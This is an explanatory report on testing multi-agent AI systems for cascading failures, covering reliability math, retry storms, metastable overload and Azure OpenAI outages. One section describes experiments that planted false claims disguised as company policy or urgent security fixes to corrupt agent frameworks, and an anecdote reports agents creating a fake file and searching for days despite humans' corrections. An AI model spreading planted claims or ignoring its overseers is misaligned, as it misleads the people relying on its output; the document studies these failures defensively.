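# Testing AI systems made of many parts for cascading failures

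## What a cascading failure is and why testing each part can miss it

In a cascading failure, a problem in one component of a system causes problems in others, which may cause more in turn. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, defines the term more narrowly as a failure that grows over time because of positive feedback. In its basic example, a service runs as several identical copies. When one copy fails from overload, its traffic moves to the remaining copies, making each of them more likely to fail as well.

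AI deployments can fail in a similar way when they have several parts that act on one another's output. An agent here means a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, calls a tool (an outside program such as a search engine or a payment service), reads the result and chooses again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can be connected in this way without exchanging messages, for example by reading and writing the same file.

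Knowledge of cascades in such systems comes from mathematical models, published accounts of outages in cloud and other infrastructure, records of incidents with deployed agents, and experiments in which researchers deliberately introduce faults.

### The refund desk

Consider an online shop that has automated its refunds. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and collects the results, receives each customer's message. Three worker agents serve it: a records agent, a policy agent and a payments agent. They have a customer database, a payments tool and a shared memory, which is a store of notes that every agent can read and write. Before any money moves, an automatic reviewer (another language model, with instructions to look for mistakes) approves or rejects the refund. An ordinary case takes ten steps:

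1. The orchestrator reads the message and classifies it as a refund request.
2. It passes the case to the records agent.
3. The records agent looks up the customer in the database.
4. It picks out the order in question.
5. It writes a summary of the order into shared memory.
6. The policy agent reads the summary.
7. It decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund.
8. It calculates the amount.
9. The orchestrator passes the decision and the amount to the payments agent.
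10. The payments agent fills in a payment request.

The reviewer then checks the request, and the payments tool sends the money.

The agents reach the database and the payments tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and programs. A client on the agent's side sends a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order number and a sum, and a server on the tool's side returns a result. The standard is widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

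A system's topology is the pattern of which parts send output to which others. A diagram of the refund desk's task assignments would show a hub with spokes, since the orchestrator hands out every task. In their earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that workers in this layout generally do not see the whole task, so a mistake by the orchestrator affects all of them. The diagram also would not show routes through shared memory, where a note from the records agent can reach the payments agent without passing through the hub.

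The example is more complex than most systems companies were running in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with industry that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding, where commercial products already start several worker agents in parallel. Customer-facing systems mostly passed a query from one narrow agent to the next, often with only one active at a time.

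### Faults, failures, triggers and loops

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Failures can cascade because when component A fails, its failure becomes an external fault for any component B that depends on it.

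Suppose the database team changes the field for order totals from pounds to pence without telling anyone. An order of £45.00 now appears as 4500, and the records agent writes "order total £4,500" into shared memory. The unannounced change is the fault, the misread figure is the error, and the false summary is the records agent's failure. That summary is then a fault in the policy agent's input. The policy agent applies the refund rules correctly and arrives at a refund of £4,500. The reviewer checks that the refund request matches the summary and approves it, and the payments tool pays the requested amount. The policy agent, the reviewer and the payments tool have all behaved as their own tests require, and no component has reported a problem.

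Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, apply the same vocabulary to tool calls. They separate timing failures, where a result comes late or never, from content failures, where a result comes but is wrong or unusable. A number in the wrong unit is a content failure that can be hard to detect because it is well formed. They also observe that current agent benchmarks assume tools answer correctly and on time, so a high score on one is little evidence that an agent can handle either kind of failure.

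A cascade starts with a trigger and can be kept going by a sustaining loop, which is a feedback loop that keeps the system failing after the trigger has gone. If the customer database slows down for two minutes, the records agent may give up waiting and repeat its lookups. The repeated lookups add to the database's work, which can keep it slow after the original problem is over. Engineers call an overload that persists in this way a metastable failure. Brooker (2021) quotes the researchers who gave this class of failure its general description, and they consider the loop, not the trigger, to be the root cause. Many different triggers can lead to the same stuck state, so fixing the loop prevents more future outages than fixing any one trigger.

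Feedback loops among agents can be driven by the content they share as well as by load. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. o3's invention triggered the search, and the file and the agents' persistent memories kept it going.

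### Four patterns that look alike

Simultaneous problems in several components may be a cascade or one of three other patterns that can leave similar log entries but need different repairs. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if engineers had repaired only the component that failed first.

| Pattern | At the refund desk | After repair of the first component to fail |
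|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A wrong order total passes from the records agent to the policy agent and on to the payments tool. | The later errors disappear. |
| Common cause | Every agent runs the same model, which misreads dates written day-first. Each agent reads the customer's message for itself and gets the date wrong. | The other agents are still wrong. |
| Chain of independent errors | Each step has its own small error rate. One case fails at the lookup, another at the calculation. | One source of error goes; the other steps fail as often as before. |
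| Coincidence | The database goes down on the afternoon when a bad update reaches the reviewer. | The reviewer's failure continues, for its own reasons. |

Common cause is the pattern that people most easily mistake for a cascade. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a shared origin "related faults" and note that they generally produce similar errors. Reid and colleagues call the language-model version "monoculture collapse" and treat it separately from cascades. In their invented example, a bank's fraud system has five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Better checks on the messages between the agents would not have helped, because no agent misled another. In the pounds-and-pence case, by contrast, a check on the summary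 could have stopped the sequence.

Real failures mix the patterns. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the workers, a wrong figure can pass from worker to worker as a cascade and then get past the reviewer because of a common cause, the shared model.

### Ten steps at 99 per cent

A shop that has tested every part might estimate the reliability of the whole by multiplication. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, every step must succeed for the proposed refund to be right, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all ten succeed is

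0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

About one case in ten goes wrong before the reviewer sees it, though no step fails more than once in a hundred. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. This is the chain of independent errors from the table, and it is already a good reason not to treat component scores as system scores. It is also the mild case, because interaction between the parts makes this calculation wrong in two ways.

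The first is that errors become correlated. Among the ten steps alone, correlation helps. The chain succeeds 90% of the time if no two steps fail on the same case, and 99% of the time if they all fail on the same cases. But correlation does harm when the reviewer shares the workers' blind spots. If the reviewer catches nine in ten bad cases, whatever went wrong in them, about 1% of all refunds go out wrong. If shared blind spots mean it catches only half of the workers' real mistakes, the figure is nearly 5%. The reviewer could still catch nine in ten in a test that uses mistakes engineers made up.

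There is good evidence that language models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that their errors are correlated, substantially more so among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. According to Reid and colleagues, when two models in the study were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a reviewer from a different developer than the workers should therefore help, but only partly.

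Adding more reviewers has limits too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among the models could have picked the right answer to those. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.1% of problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

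Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their own average, so averaging them reduces that variation. But the averages themselves were inaccurate, and different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that discount extreme values. The study does not identify the cause.

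The second problem with the calculation is that a failing step changes the load or input of the other steps. The 99% figure describes a step under test conditions, usually with correct input and a responsive database. Google gives an example of how quickly extra load can push a component outside those conditions. One cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second. When a second cluster fails, its traffic moves to the first, which now receives 1,200. Servers in the first cluster begin to crash, and it soon completes well under 1,000. A service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began crashing at 11,000 will probably keep crashing even after load drops to 9,000, because few of its servers are up at any moment. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 before the service recovers.

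Suppose repeated lookups at the refund desk overload the database until step 3 succeeds only half the time. The chance of a clean case then drops from 90% to about 46% for every customer who writes in during that period. Testing the records agent against an idle database would not have revealed this problem.

A wrong input can also set off a cascade, without any overload. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. In the multiplication, this counts as one failed case, the same as a typo in a confirmation email. Shared memory can also prolong the damage. A false note about the refund rules, written during one case, can spoil every later case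 that uses it. A component test typically starts with empty memory, so it can miss this problem.

### What "emergent" means here

Writers on multi-agent systems often call such failures emergent. Here the word means only that no test of a single component in isolation would reveal the failure. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

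According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version of MCP removed the means of resuming a broken response. If the connection breaks while a request is in progress, the client must send it again as a new request with a new identification number. This can cause a double refund. If the payments server refunds a customer £45 but loses the connection before it can report success, the client sends the request again, and the server treats it as a new instruction and pays another £45. Both parts pass when tested alone, because the server pays once for each valid request and the client repeats a lost request as the standard requires. The error appears only when they run together. The remedy also involves both, since the request needs a case number that the server can use to recognise a repeat.

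Some emergent failures also arise because agents can behave differently in a team than they do alone. Even so, tests of single parts can be much more informative than they usually are. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured whether individual agents amplify, weaken or correct errors in their input, then combined these measurements in a model of how the agents are connected. The combined model's predictions of how errors would spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened across six multi-agent workflows built on three base models, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Component tests that include bad input, together with an accurate map of the connections, can therefore anticipate much of what tests with clean input miss. However, the workflows dealt with knowledge and reasoning questions, so the results may not carry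 over to a desk that moves money and whose database can be overloaded.

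## Mathematical models of how failures spread and persist

Yu and colleagues' model predicts how an error in one agent's message affects later messages, but it doesn't cover a database that stays overloaded. Other models cover overload, and some are simple enough to work through by hand. Each model below describes one mechanism and has parameters that testers can estimate.

### Branching processes

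Suppose every failure directly causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next generation, R² in the generation after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), provided R is below 1.

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, and 10 when R is 0.9. Small changes in R matter most when R is close to 1. If each false note in the refund desk's shared memory spoils 0.9 later notes on average, one mistake produces ten bad notes. A check that lowers R to 0.8 halves the total to five. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. A real cascade may still die out by chance, but it can also continue until no parts are left to affect.

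Cascades vary widely in size around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. With R at 0.9, about 41% of initial failures cause no others, yet the average cascade has ten failures and the standard deviation is 30. Even with R at 1.33, about 55% of cascades die out. A tester who injects one fault and sees no spread has therefore learned very little about R.

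In a small system, there is no sudden change at R = 1. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents, with 500 runs for each setting. The claim reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and in 19.6% when R was 1.2.

The formula assumes that each failure causes others independently, that R stays the same, and that there are always more parts left to fail. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies it to blackouts, where R is below 1 and the outages always die out. The method ignores the physics of the grid, but power engineers accept its simplifications because they can estimate its parameters from a fairly small set of outages and then predict how large cascades will be. Independence is harder to defend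 for language-model agents, because shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats independence only as a baseline and recommends estimating R separately for each deployment.

A tester can measure R by injecting a fault and counting the failures it directly causes. Niu and colleagues did this with six agents, all copies of grok-4.3, by giving one a false claim about a fictional task. In every layout, about a third of the agents that heard the claim from the first agent adopted it. R therefore rose with the number of neighbours each agent had, from 0.667 with two to 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five (every other agent).

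These values did not predict the final size of the cascades. With two neighbours each, the agents form a ring, and the formula predicts two adopters beyond the first agent. The average was one, over the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end. The difference comes from the shape of the ring. An agent that picks up the claim from one neighbour has only one other neighbour to pass it to, so after the first generation R falls from 2/3 to 1/3:

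2/3 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1.

With five neighbours each, R was well above 1, but the cascade stopped after the first generation, at an average of 1.667 adopters, because every agent had already heard the claim. With only twelve tasks, the close agreement with the arithmetic may be partly luck. Still, in a small team it is worth following each cascade to its end as well as counting the first generation.

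### Retry amplification

A program that gets no answer from a database will often try again. If several layers of software do this, their attempts multiply. In Google's example, the code in a user's browser calls a front end, which calls a back end, which calls a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database fails every time, the back end tries four times and reports failure, the front end repeats the whole process four times, and so does the browser:

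4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls for one click.

The refund desk could reach the same number if its MCP client, records agent and orchestrator each made up to four attempts. Such layers are easy to overlook in agent systems, because a model can repeat a lookup even when no engineer wrote a retry rule.

Sixty-four is the worst case. Suppose instead that each database call fails with probability p, independently of the others. The three layers then behave like one caller that stops at the first success or after 64 failures, and the expected number of calls is

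(1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p).

This is the branching sum again, cut off at 64 terms, with p in place of R because each failed call leads to one more. The expected number of calls is 1.1 when p is 0.1, 2 when p is 0.5, and 10 when p is 0.9. It reaches 64 only when every call fails. A test that makes one lookup in ten fail would therefore make the system look much safer than it is, because an outage could multiply its traffic 64 times.

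The calculation treats p as fixed, but retries can increase p by adding to the load. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later, along with 10,100 new requests. The server now receives 10,200 and rejects 200, and a second later it rejects 300, so the overload keeps growing even though the number of users has not changed.

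The test for this is to make the lowest layer reject every call and count the calls that arrive for each user request. The calls should be counted at the database, because searching the logs for identical requests would miss any attempt in which an agent reworded its query or switched to another tool. The count for agents will also vary between runs, so its upper range matters more than its average. Google recommends retrying at only one level where possible, which would reduce the worst case here from 64 calls to four. It also suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each process, and a distinct error code for overload so that callers stop retrying.

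### Metastable failure

Retries can keep an overload going after its trigger has disappeared. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this behaviour in general terms, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) adds a mathematical model. Brooker thinks the earlier paper overstates how new the idea is, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about similar problems.

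Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and its clients retry a failed request three times, so each request can become four. For simplicity, assume that every request fails while the service is overloaded.

The service can handle 1,000 requests a second, so it runs normally at a demand of 700. If a hardware fault briefly cuts its capacity to 600, requests begin to fail, clients retry them, and the load climbs towards 4 × 700 = 2,800. When the hardware recovers, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 2,800, so all requests continue to fail and trigger retries. The service recovers only if demand falls below 250, so that four times the demand is less than its capacity.

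| Demand per second | Load in normal operation | Load once every request is failing | Does the service recover by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 700 | 2,800 | No |
| 300 | 300 | 1,200 | No |
| 240 | 240 | 960 | Yes |

Between 250 and 1,000 requests a second, the service can be either healthy or stuck at exactly the same demand. Huang and colleagues call this range vulnerable and the range below it stable. Their general formula for the boundary is

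stable limit = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity).

The second factor accounts for overloads that also slow the service down. If overload halved this service's capacity, for example because its computers had to spend time clearing memory, the limit would be 1,000 / (4 × 2) = 125. If the retry policy has no cap, there is no stable range. That is a good reason to give an agent a fixed limit on tool calls, since its loop may not otherwise have one.

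A vulnerable service fails only if a trigger uses up the spare 300 requests a second, by raising demand, lowering capacity or both. The trigger must also last long enough for retries to multiply the load by more than 1,000/700, or about 1.43. If engineers remove it before then, the service recovers.

Operators often run services in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is much cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the same system can serve 3,000. If the cache is suddenly emptied, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Requests then time out before the application can store the answers, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues, even without retries.

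Some feedback is essential, however. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) starts from a textbook queue in which requests arrive at random and nobody retries. Such a queue is stable if work arrives more slowly than the server can do it, and unstable otherwise. When retries are added, the analysis finds a third kind of behaviour, in which retries can keep a full queue full even though only 9.5 requests arrive a second and the server can handle 10.

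Huang and colleagues showed how sensitive the boundary can be in an experiment on a database kept as three copies. It handled about 6,200 successful requests a second, and clients retried up to four times after waiting three seconds. The researchers slowed down the main copy by taking away most of its processor time:

- After a 78% cut for ten seconds, the database recovered.
- After an 80% cut for ten seconds, it did not recover in a run of 500 seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successful requests fell to about 600.
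- After an 80% cut for nine seconds, it recovered.
- After an 80% cut for ten seconds with about 30% less demand, it recovered.

A single pass-or-fail result would have been misleading here, because a difference of one second or two percentage points changed the outcome. A more useful test varies the trigger's size, its duration and the demand, and maps where the system stops recovering. Load in the failed run rose about threefold, although four retries allow up to five attempts per request. The stable limit is therefore a cautious bound, and a system may recover from some triggers at a demand well above it.

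The demand at which a stuck system recovers is also worth measuring. A tester would make the example service fail at 700 requests a second, remove the trigger, and then lower demand in steps, expecting recovery near 250. Google recommends testing with both sudden and gradual increases in load, since a gradual increase gives caches time to fill. Such tests are expensive, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes first using queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to find the conditions in which a service is likely to be vulnerable.

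### Error adoption among agents

An agent can pass on a false claim without any component being overloaded. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process in rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In each round, reading one adopter's output makes an agent adopt the claim with probability β, and an adopter drops the claim, for whatever reason, with probability δ. The number aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise.

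The chance that agent j fails to pass the claim to agent i in one round is 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). If exposures are independent, the chance that all of i's sources fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t)).

An agent relies on the claim in the next round either because it already did and kept it, or because it did not and has now adopted it. This gives the update rule:

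sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

Early in a cascade all the probabilities are small, so their products with one another are negligible. The chance of new adoption is then roughly β times the sum of the sources' probabilities, and the rule for all agents together becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t).

Here A is the matrix of all the aᵢⱼ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves s(t) unchanged. Applying the rule again and again multiplies the probabilities by a factor that settles at 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication graph. The claim spreads at first if this factor is greater than 1, so the condition for early growth is

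βρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. For a communication graph, it measures how fast the number of routes a message can take grows with each extra step. If four agents all read one another, every route can continue in three directions, so the spectral radius is 3. If a hub exchanges messages with three workers, a route can go from the hub to any worker, but from a worker only back to the hub. The number of routes triples every two steps, so the spectral radius is √3 (about 1.73). In a one-way chain, every route eventually ends, so the spectral radius is 0.

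Dividing βρ(A) by δ gives a rough counterpart of R in the branching model. An adopter holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, and β and ρ(A) determine how many others it persuades in each round. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius, with decay below 1 and growth above 1. It uses a separate reproduction number to measure how efficiently unsupported claims spread.

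For one set of runs in AutoGen, a framework whose agents share a group chat, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10. With four agents, the early growth factor is 1 − 0.10 + 0.26 × 3 = 1.68. If one agent starts with the claim, the full update rule raises average adoption from 25% to 42%, 57% and then 68% over three rounds. The early-growth approximation gives 71% after two rounds because it doesn't account for there being fewer agents left to adopt the claim.

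Xie and colleagues also estimated the parameters from logs of attacks on six frameworks. In these attacks, they planted a false claim disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The spectral radii in the table follow from their descriptions of the four-agent systems.

| Topology | Framework | β | δ | Spectral radius | Runs with a corrupted final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh (all read all) | AutoGen | 0.363 | 0.002 | 3 | 98.6% |
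| Mesh | CAMEL | 0.270 | 0.010 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Star (hub and workers) | CrewAI | 0.220 | 0.020 | 1.73 | 42.2% |
| Star | LangGraph | 0.470 | 0.000 | 1.73 | 99.7% |
| Chain (one-way) | LangChain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0 | 96.1% |
| Chain | MetaGPT | 0.593 | 0.000 | 0 | 94.4% |

CrewAI and LangGraph have the same topology but very different results, so the pattern of connections alone does not determine how far a claim spreads.

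### Where the early-growth condition fails

The problem is clearest in the two chains. In both, each role reads only what earlier roles produced, and the chain Xie and colleagues used to calibrate their model also runs strictly in one direction. Such a chain has a spectral radius of 0, so the condition can never hold. Yet the planted claim corrupted the final result in about 95% of the chain runs.

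The mathematics is consistent because the spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, while a pipeline finishes after a few. With β at 0.985, a claim has about a 0.985³ ≈ 96% chance of surviving three hand-offs, close to the share recorded for LangChain. An error that would eventually have died out can still give a customer the wrong refund first. The condition is also sensitive to small design changes. If one role in a chain can send work back to the role before it, the spectral radius jumps from 0 to 1, although the error could reach the end just as easily without that link.

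The approach of Yu and colleagues suits one-way workflows better. It adds up an error's effect along every route the error can take, and the sum is finite because the run is finite. When agents work in repeated rounds, the approach treats each turn as a separate step, which turns a loop into a longer one-way path. Suppose that each hand-off at the refund desk passes on half of an error's effect. A wrong summary that goes from the records agent to the policy agent, the orchestrator and then the payments agent arrives with 0.5³ = 0.125 of its original effect. If the payments agent also reads the summary directly from shared memory, that route adds 0.5, for a total of 0.625. A tester can estimate the fraction that each hand-off passes on by comparing runs that have an injected fault with otherwise identical runs that don't. The totals measure how much the output changes, not the probability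 of failure.

A second difficulty is that the estimates of δ are close to zero, which makes the ratio βρ(A)/δ extremely sensitive to small changes in δ. For AutoGen, the ratio is about 8 with the values in the worked example and about 545 with those in the table. For LangGraph, calculating the ratio from the table would mean dividing by zero. Xie and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on the difference βρ(A) − δ instead.

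The sign of that difference is not very informative either. When δ is zero, any β above zero predicts growth in any system with a loop. With the strictest version of a message-screening defence, LangGraph had a β of 0.04 and a δ of 0. The difference was still positive, at 0.07, but final adoption was only 4%. At 7% growth a round, adoption takes about ten rounds to double, and the work may be over by then. The size of the difference and the number of rounds are more useful. Xie and colleagues describe the indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

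Their calibration was also a weak test of recovery. It used five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per topology, and tracked a random codeword instead of a false claim. A codeword cannot be wrong, so an agent has no reason to correct it. For each topology, the researchers fitted two parameters to four points on an average curve. They also started every simulated agent at the average adoption seen in the first round, so even the far end of the simulated chain had some of the "error" from the beginning.

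Testers could measure δ better by planting a claim that agents can check and counting how often adopters abandon it. If none do, testers should not report δ as zero. With no recoveries in 300 independent observations, each of one adopter for one round, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% per round.

The model also assumes that each added connection increases exposure. Niu and colleagues show that this depends on how agents use their connections. If every link carries the same amount of communication, R rises with the number of links. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, R stays the same however many readers it has. Testers comparing topologies therefore need to record how much each agent sends and reads, or they may mistake the effect of extra messages for an effect of layout.

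Links also let agents correct one another. In a worked example from Niu and colleagues, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. Reaching 90% accuracy takes 16 neighbours. If an agent exposed to a false claim adopts it a third of the time, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and reaches 1 with 25, so the usable range lies between those two numbers of neighbours. If adoption is twice as likely, R is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, and no layout is both accurate enough and safe from growth. The example assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so they would probably need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, which would narrow the usable range.

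Independence is just as doubtful an assumption for the spread of errors. The model of Xie and colleagues treats exposures as independent, so with β at 0.3, an agent that reads output from three adopters of a claim has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of adopting it. If the three are repeating one note from shared memory, and the reader notices, the chance may be nearer 30%. If the reader treats agreement among colleagues as confirmation, the chance may be above 66%.

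Averages can also mislead when agents run on the same model. Suppose half of all false claims look plausible to that model and pass each hand-off 90% of the time, while the rest pass only 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50%, which suggests that about 6% of claims would survive four hand-offs. In fact, about 33% would survive, nearly all of them plausible. A tester can look for both effects by exposing an agent to several different false claims, each from one, two and then three sources. If exposures act independently and β is 0.3, the adoption rates would be 30%, 51% and 66%.

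## Outages in cloud, AI-serving and other infrastructure

In real outages, the feedback loop that keeps a failure going often involves a component meant to keep the service healthy, such as a health check or a traffic router. Responders have to find that loop while the outage is still going on. Microsoft's accounts of two failures of Azure OpenAI, a cloud service many companies use to access OpenAI's models, are detailed enough to follow this process almost minute by minute.

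### Azure OpenAI, 29 May 2026: a flood of retries

At 09:39 UTC on 29 May, requests to Azure OpenAI began to fail or slow down in several regions. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) gives an interim account that traces the problem to very high memory use in a backend load-balancing service. At 12:17 engineers disabled a component that seemed to be causing the instability, and by 12:40 the service was recovering. By 14:40 they had confirmed that the problem had returned.

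This time they found a spike of retries from another internal service. That service was a trusted caller of the backend with no adequate limit on its request rate, and the system did not automatically add capacity. At 16:30 engineers identified the caller and moved its traffic to a separate group of servers. Service returned to normal at 17:05, almost seven and a half hours after the first failures.

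Microsoft added in its final review that a change in how the system reported errors had caused up to 48 extra retries for each failed request, and that the early fix had seemed to work only because traffic had fallen.

Calling programs often decide whether to retry based on the type of error they receive. A change in error reporting can therefore multiply the load on a service without affecting successful requests. The table applies the earlier retry formula to a caller that retries up to three times and to one that retries up to 48 times, assuming that attempts fail independently.

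| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts per request, up to 3 extra | Average attempts per request, up to 48 extra |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 9.94 |
| 100% | 4 | 49 |

The two callers send virtually the same amount of traffic when one attempt in ten fails, but one sends twelve times as much as the other when every attempt fails. Since 48 was a maximum, traffic on 29 May probably grew by less than the figure in the last row.

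The false recovery is expected under the metastable model, in which a stuck service can recover on its own if demand drops far enough. If demand drops just after engineers make a change, they credit the change with the recovery. Trying out a fix to the refund desk on a quiet evening therefore doesn't show that the fix works. A fair test would return demand to the level at which the failure began, and would include a second run with the same demand but no fix.

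### Azure OpenAI, 29 September 2026: a restart loop

When a request reaches Azure OpenAI, a backend service looks up the settings of the account that sent it. The backend reads them from a cache, which is a fast store of recently used data, or from a database. Other internal services keep their own copies of the settings so that they don't have to ask the backend every time. According to the final review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the outage in the Sweden Central region developed as follows:

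1. At 09:38 UTC, during the region's peak hours, Microsoft began a planned update of one of these internal services. The update cleared the service's stored copies.
2. The service had to ask the backend for the settings again. Two defects in how it read its own cache made matters worse by sending most lookups to the backend. By about 10:00, traffic to the backend was some 20 times its normal level.
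3. The backend's cache reached its limit and slowed down. Requests held their network connections open for longer, and clients' retries added more requests.
4. The machines running the backend used up their network connections, so it could not open new ones to its cache or its database.
5. An automatic health check required each running copy of the backend to connect to the database. Copies that could not connect failed the check and restarted.
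6. With fewer copies available, each of the others received more traffic, including further retries.

When replies slow down, a service can run out of connections much sooner than it would from the rise in traffic alone. The number of connections in use equals the rate of requests multiplied by the time each request holds its connection. If traffic rises 20-fold and slow replies make each connection last three times as long, the service needs 60 times as many connections.

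By 11:30 engineers knew that the backend was timing out when it tried to reach its cache and database. They suspected the database, and did not confirm that it was healthy until 13:55. Microsoft's network measurements did not clearly show that connections had run out. Engineers changed the number of backend copies, then gave them more computing power and memory, but these changes had little effect.

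At 15:40 the engineers changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection. The restarts stopped, and the service had recovered by 15:58. The engineers did not trace the extra traffic that triggered the outage to the morning's update until 16:30, about half an hour after the service recovered. This is good evidence that the loop deserves more attention than the trigger. Microsoft attributes the length of the outage mainly to the health check.

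The outage may not have been metastable in the strict sense. The review does not give the traffic level at 15:40, and the two cache defects may still have been causing extra requests. If so, the trigger was still present, and the restart loop was making a continuing overload much worse.

Health checks can also be too lenient, as in an outage of Azure's networking gateways the next day. When a restriction expired, a large number of postponed updates resumed at once, and many gateways restarted and requested their settings from a shared service. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, so the surge overwhelmed the service. Some gateways run as a pair so that one can work while the other updates. The health check marked the first as healthy before it had recovered its routing information, so the update moved on to the second, and for a time neither could carry traffic. After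 about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways fell back on the last working settings stored locally, which restored their connections.

Either mistake could happen at the refund desk. If a monitor restarts the records agent whenever the database is slow, the agent loses its place in every open case and repeats lookups that add to the database's load. If the monitor only checks that the agent's program is running, it may send new cases to an agent that has restarted without its instructions or notes. A test should cover both mistakes by cutting an agent off from a healthy database and by bringing an agent back before its instructions and notes are fully restored.

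A model service can disrupt the agents that depend on it without stopping completely. Templafy, a document software company, described another Azure OpenAI outage from the customer's side in *AI Services are impacted by an Azure Open AI services incident* (2026). On 8 June, slow responses and timeouts delayed its AI assistant and document agents for about seven hours, and some tasks appeared stuck while the agents were drafting. Templafy plans to add alerts for unusual growth in waiting requests, among other improvements. A monitor that counts only failed requests could miss such a backlog.

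### Similar loops in other infrastructure

In October 2025, a latent defect disrupted DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon Web Services (AWS) products use, in the company's Northern Virginia region. The defect was in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Programs could no longer find DynamoDB's address, and the failure spread to services that start new virtual servers and run customers' code (InfoQ, 2025).

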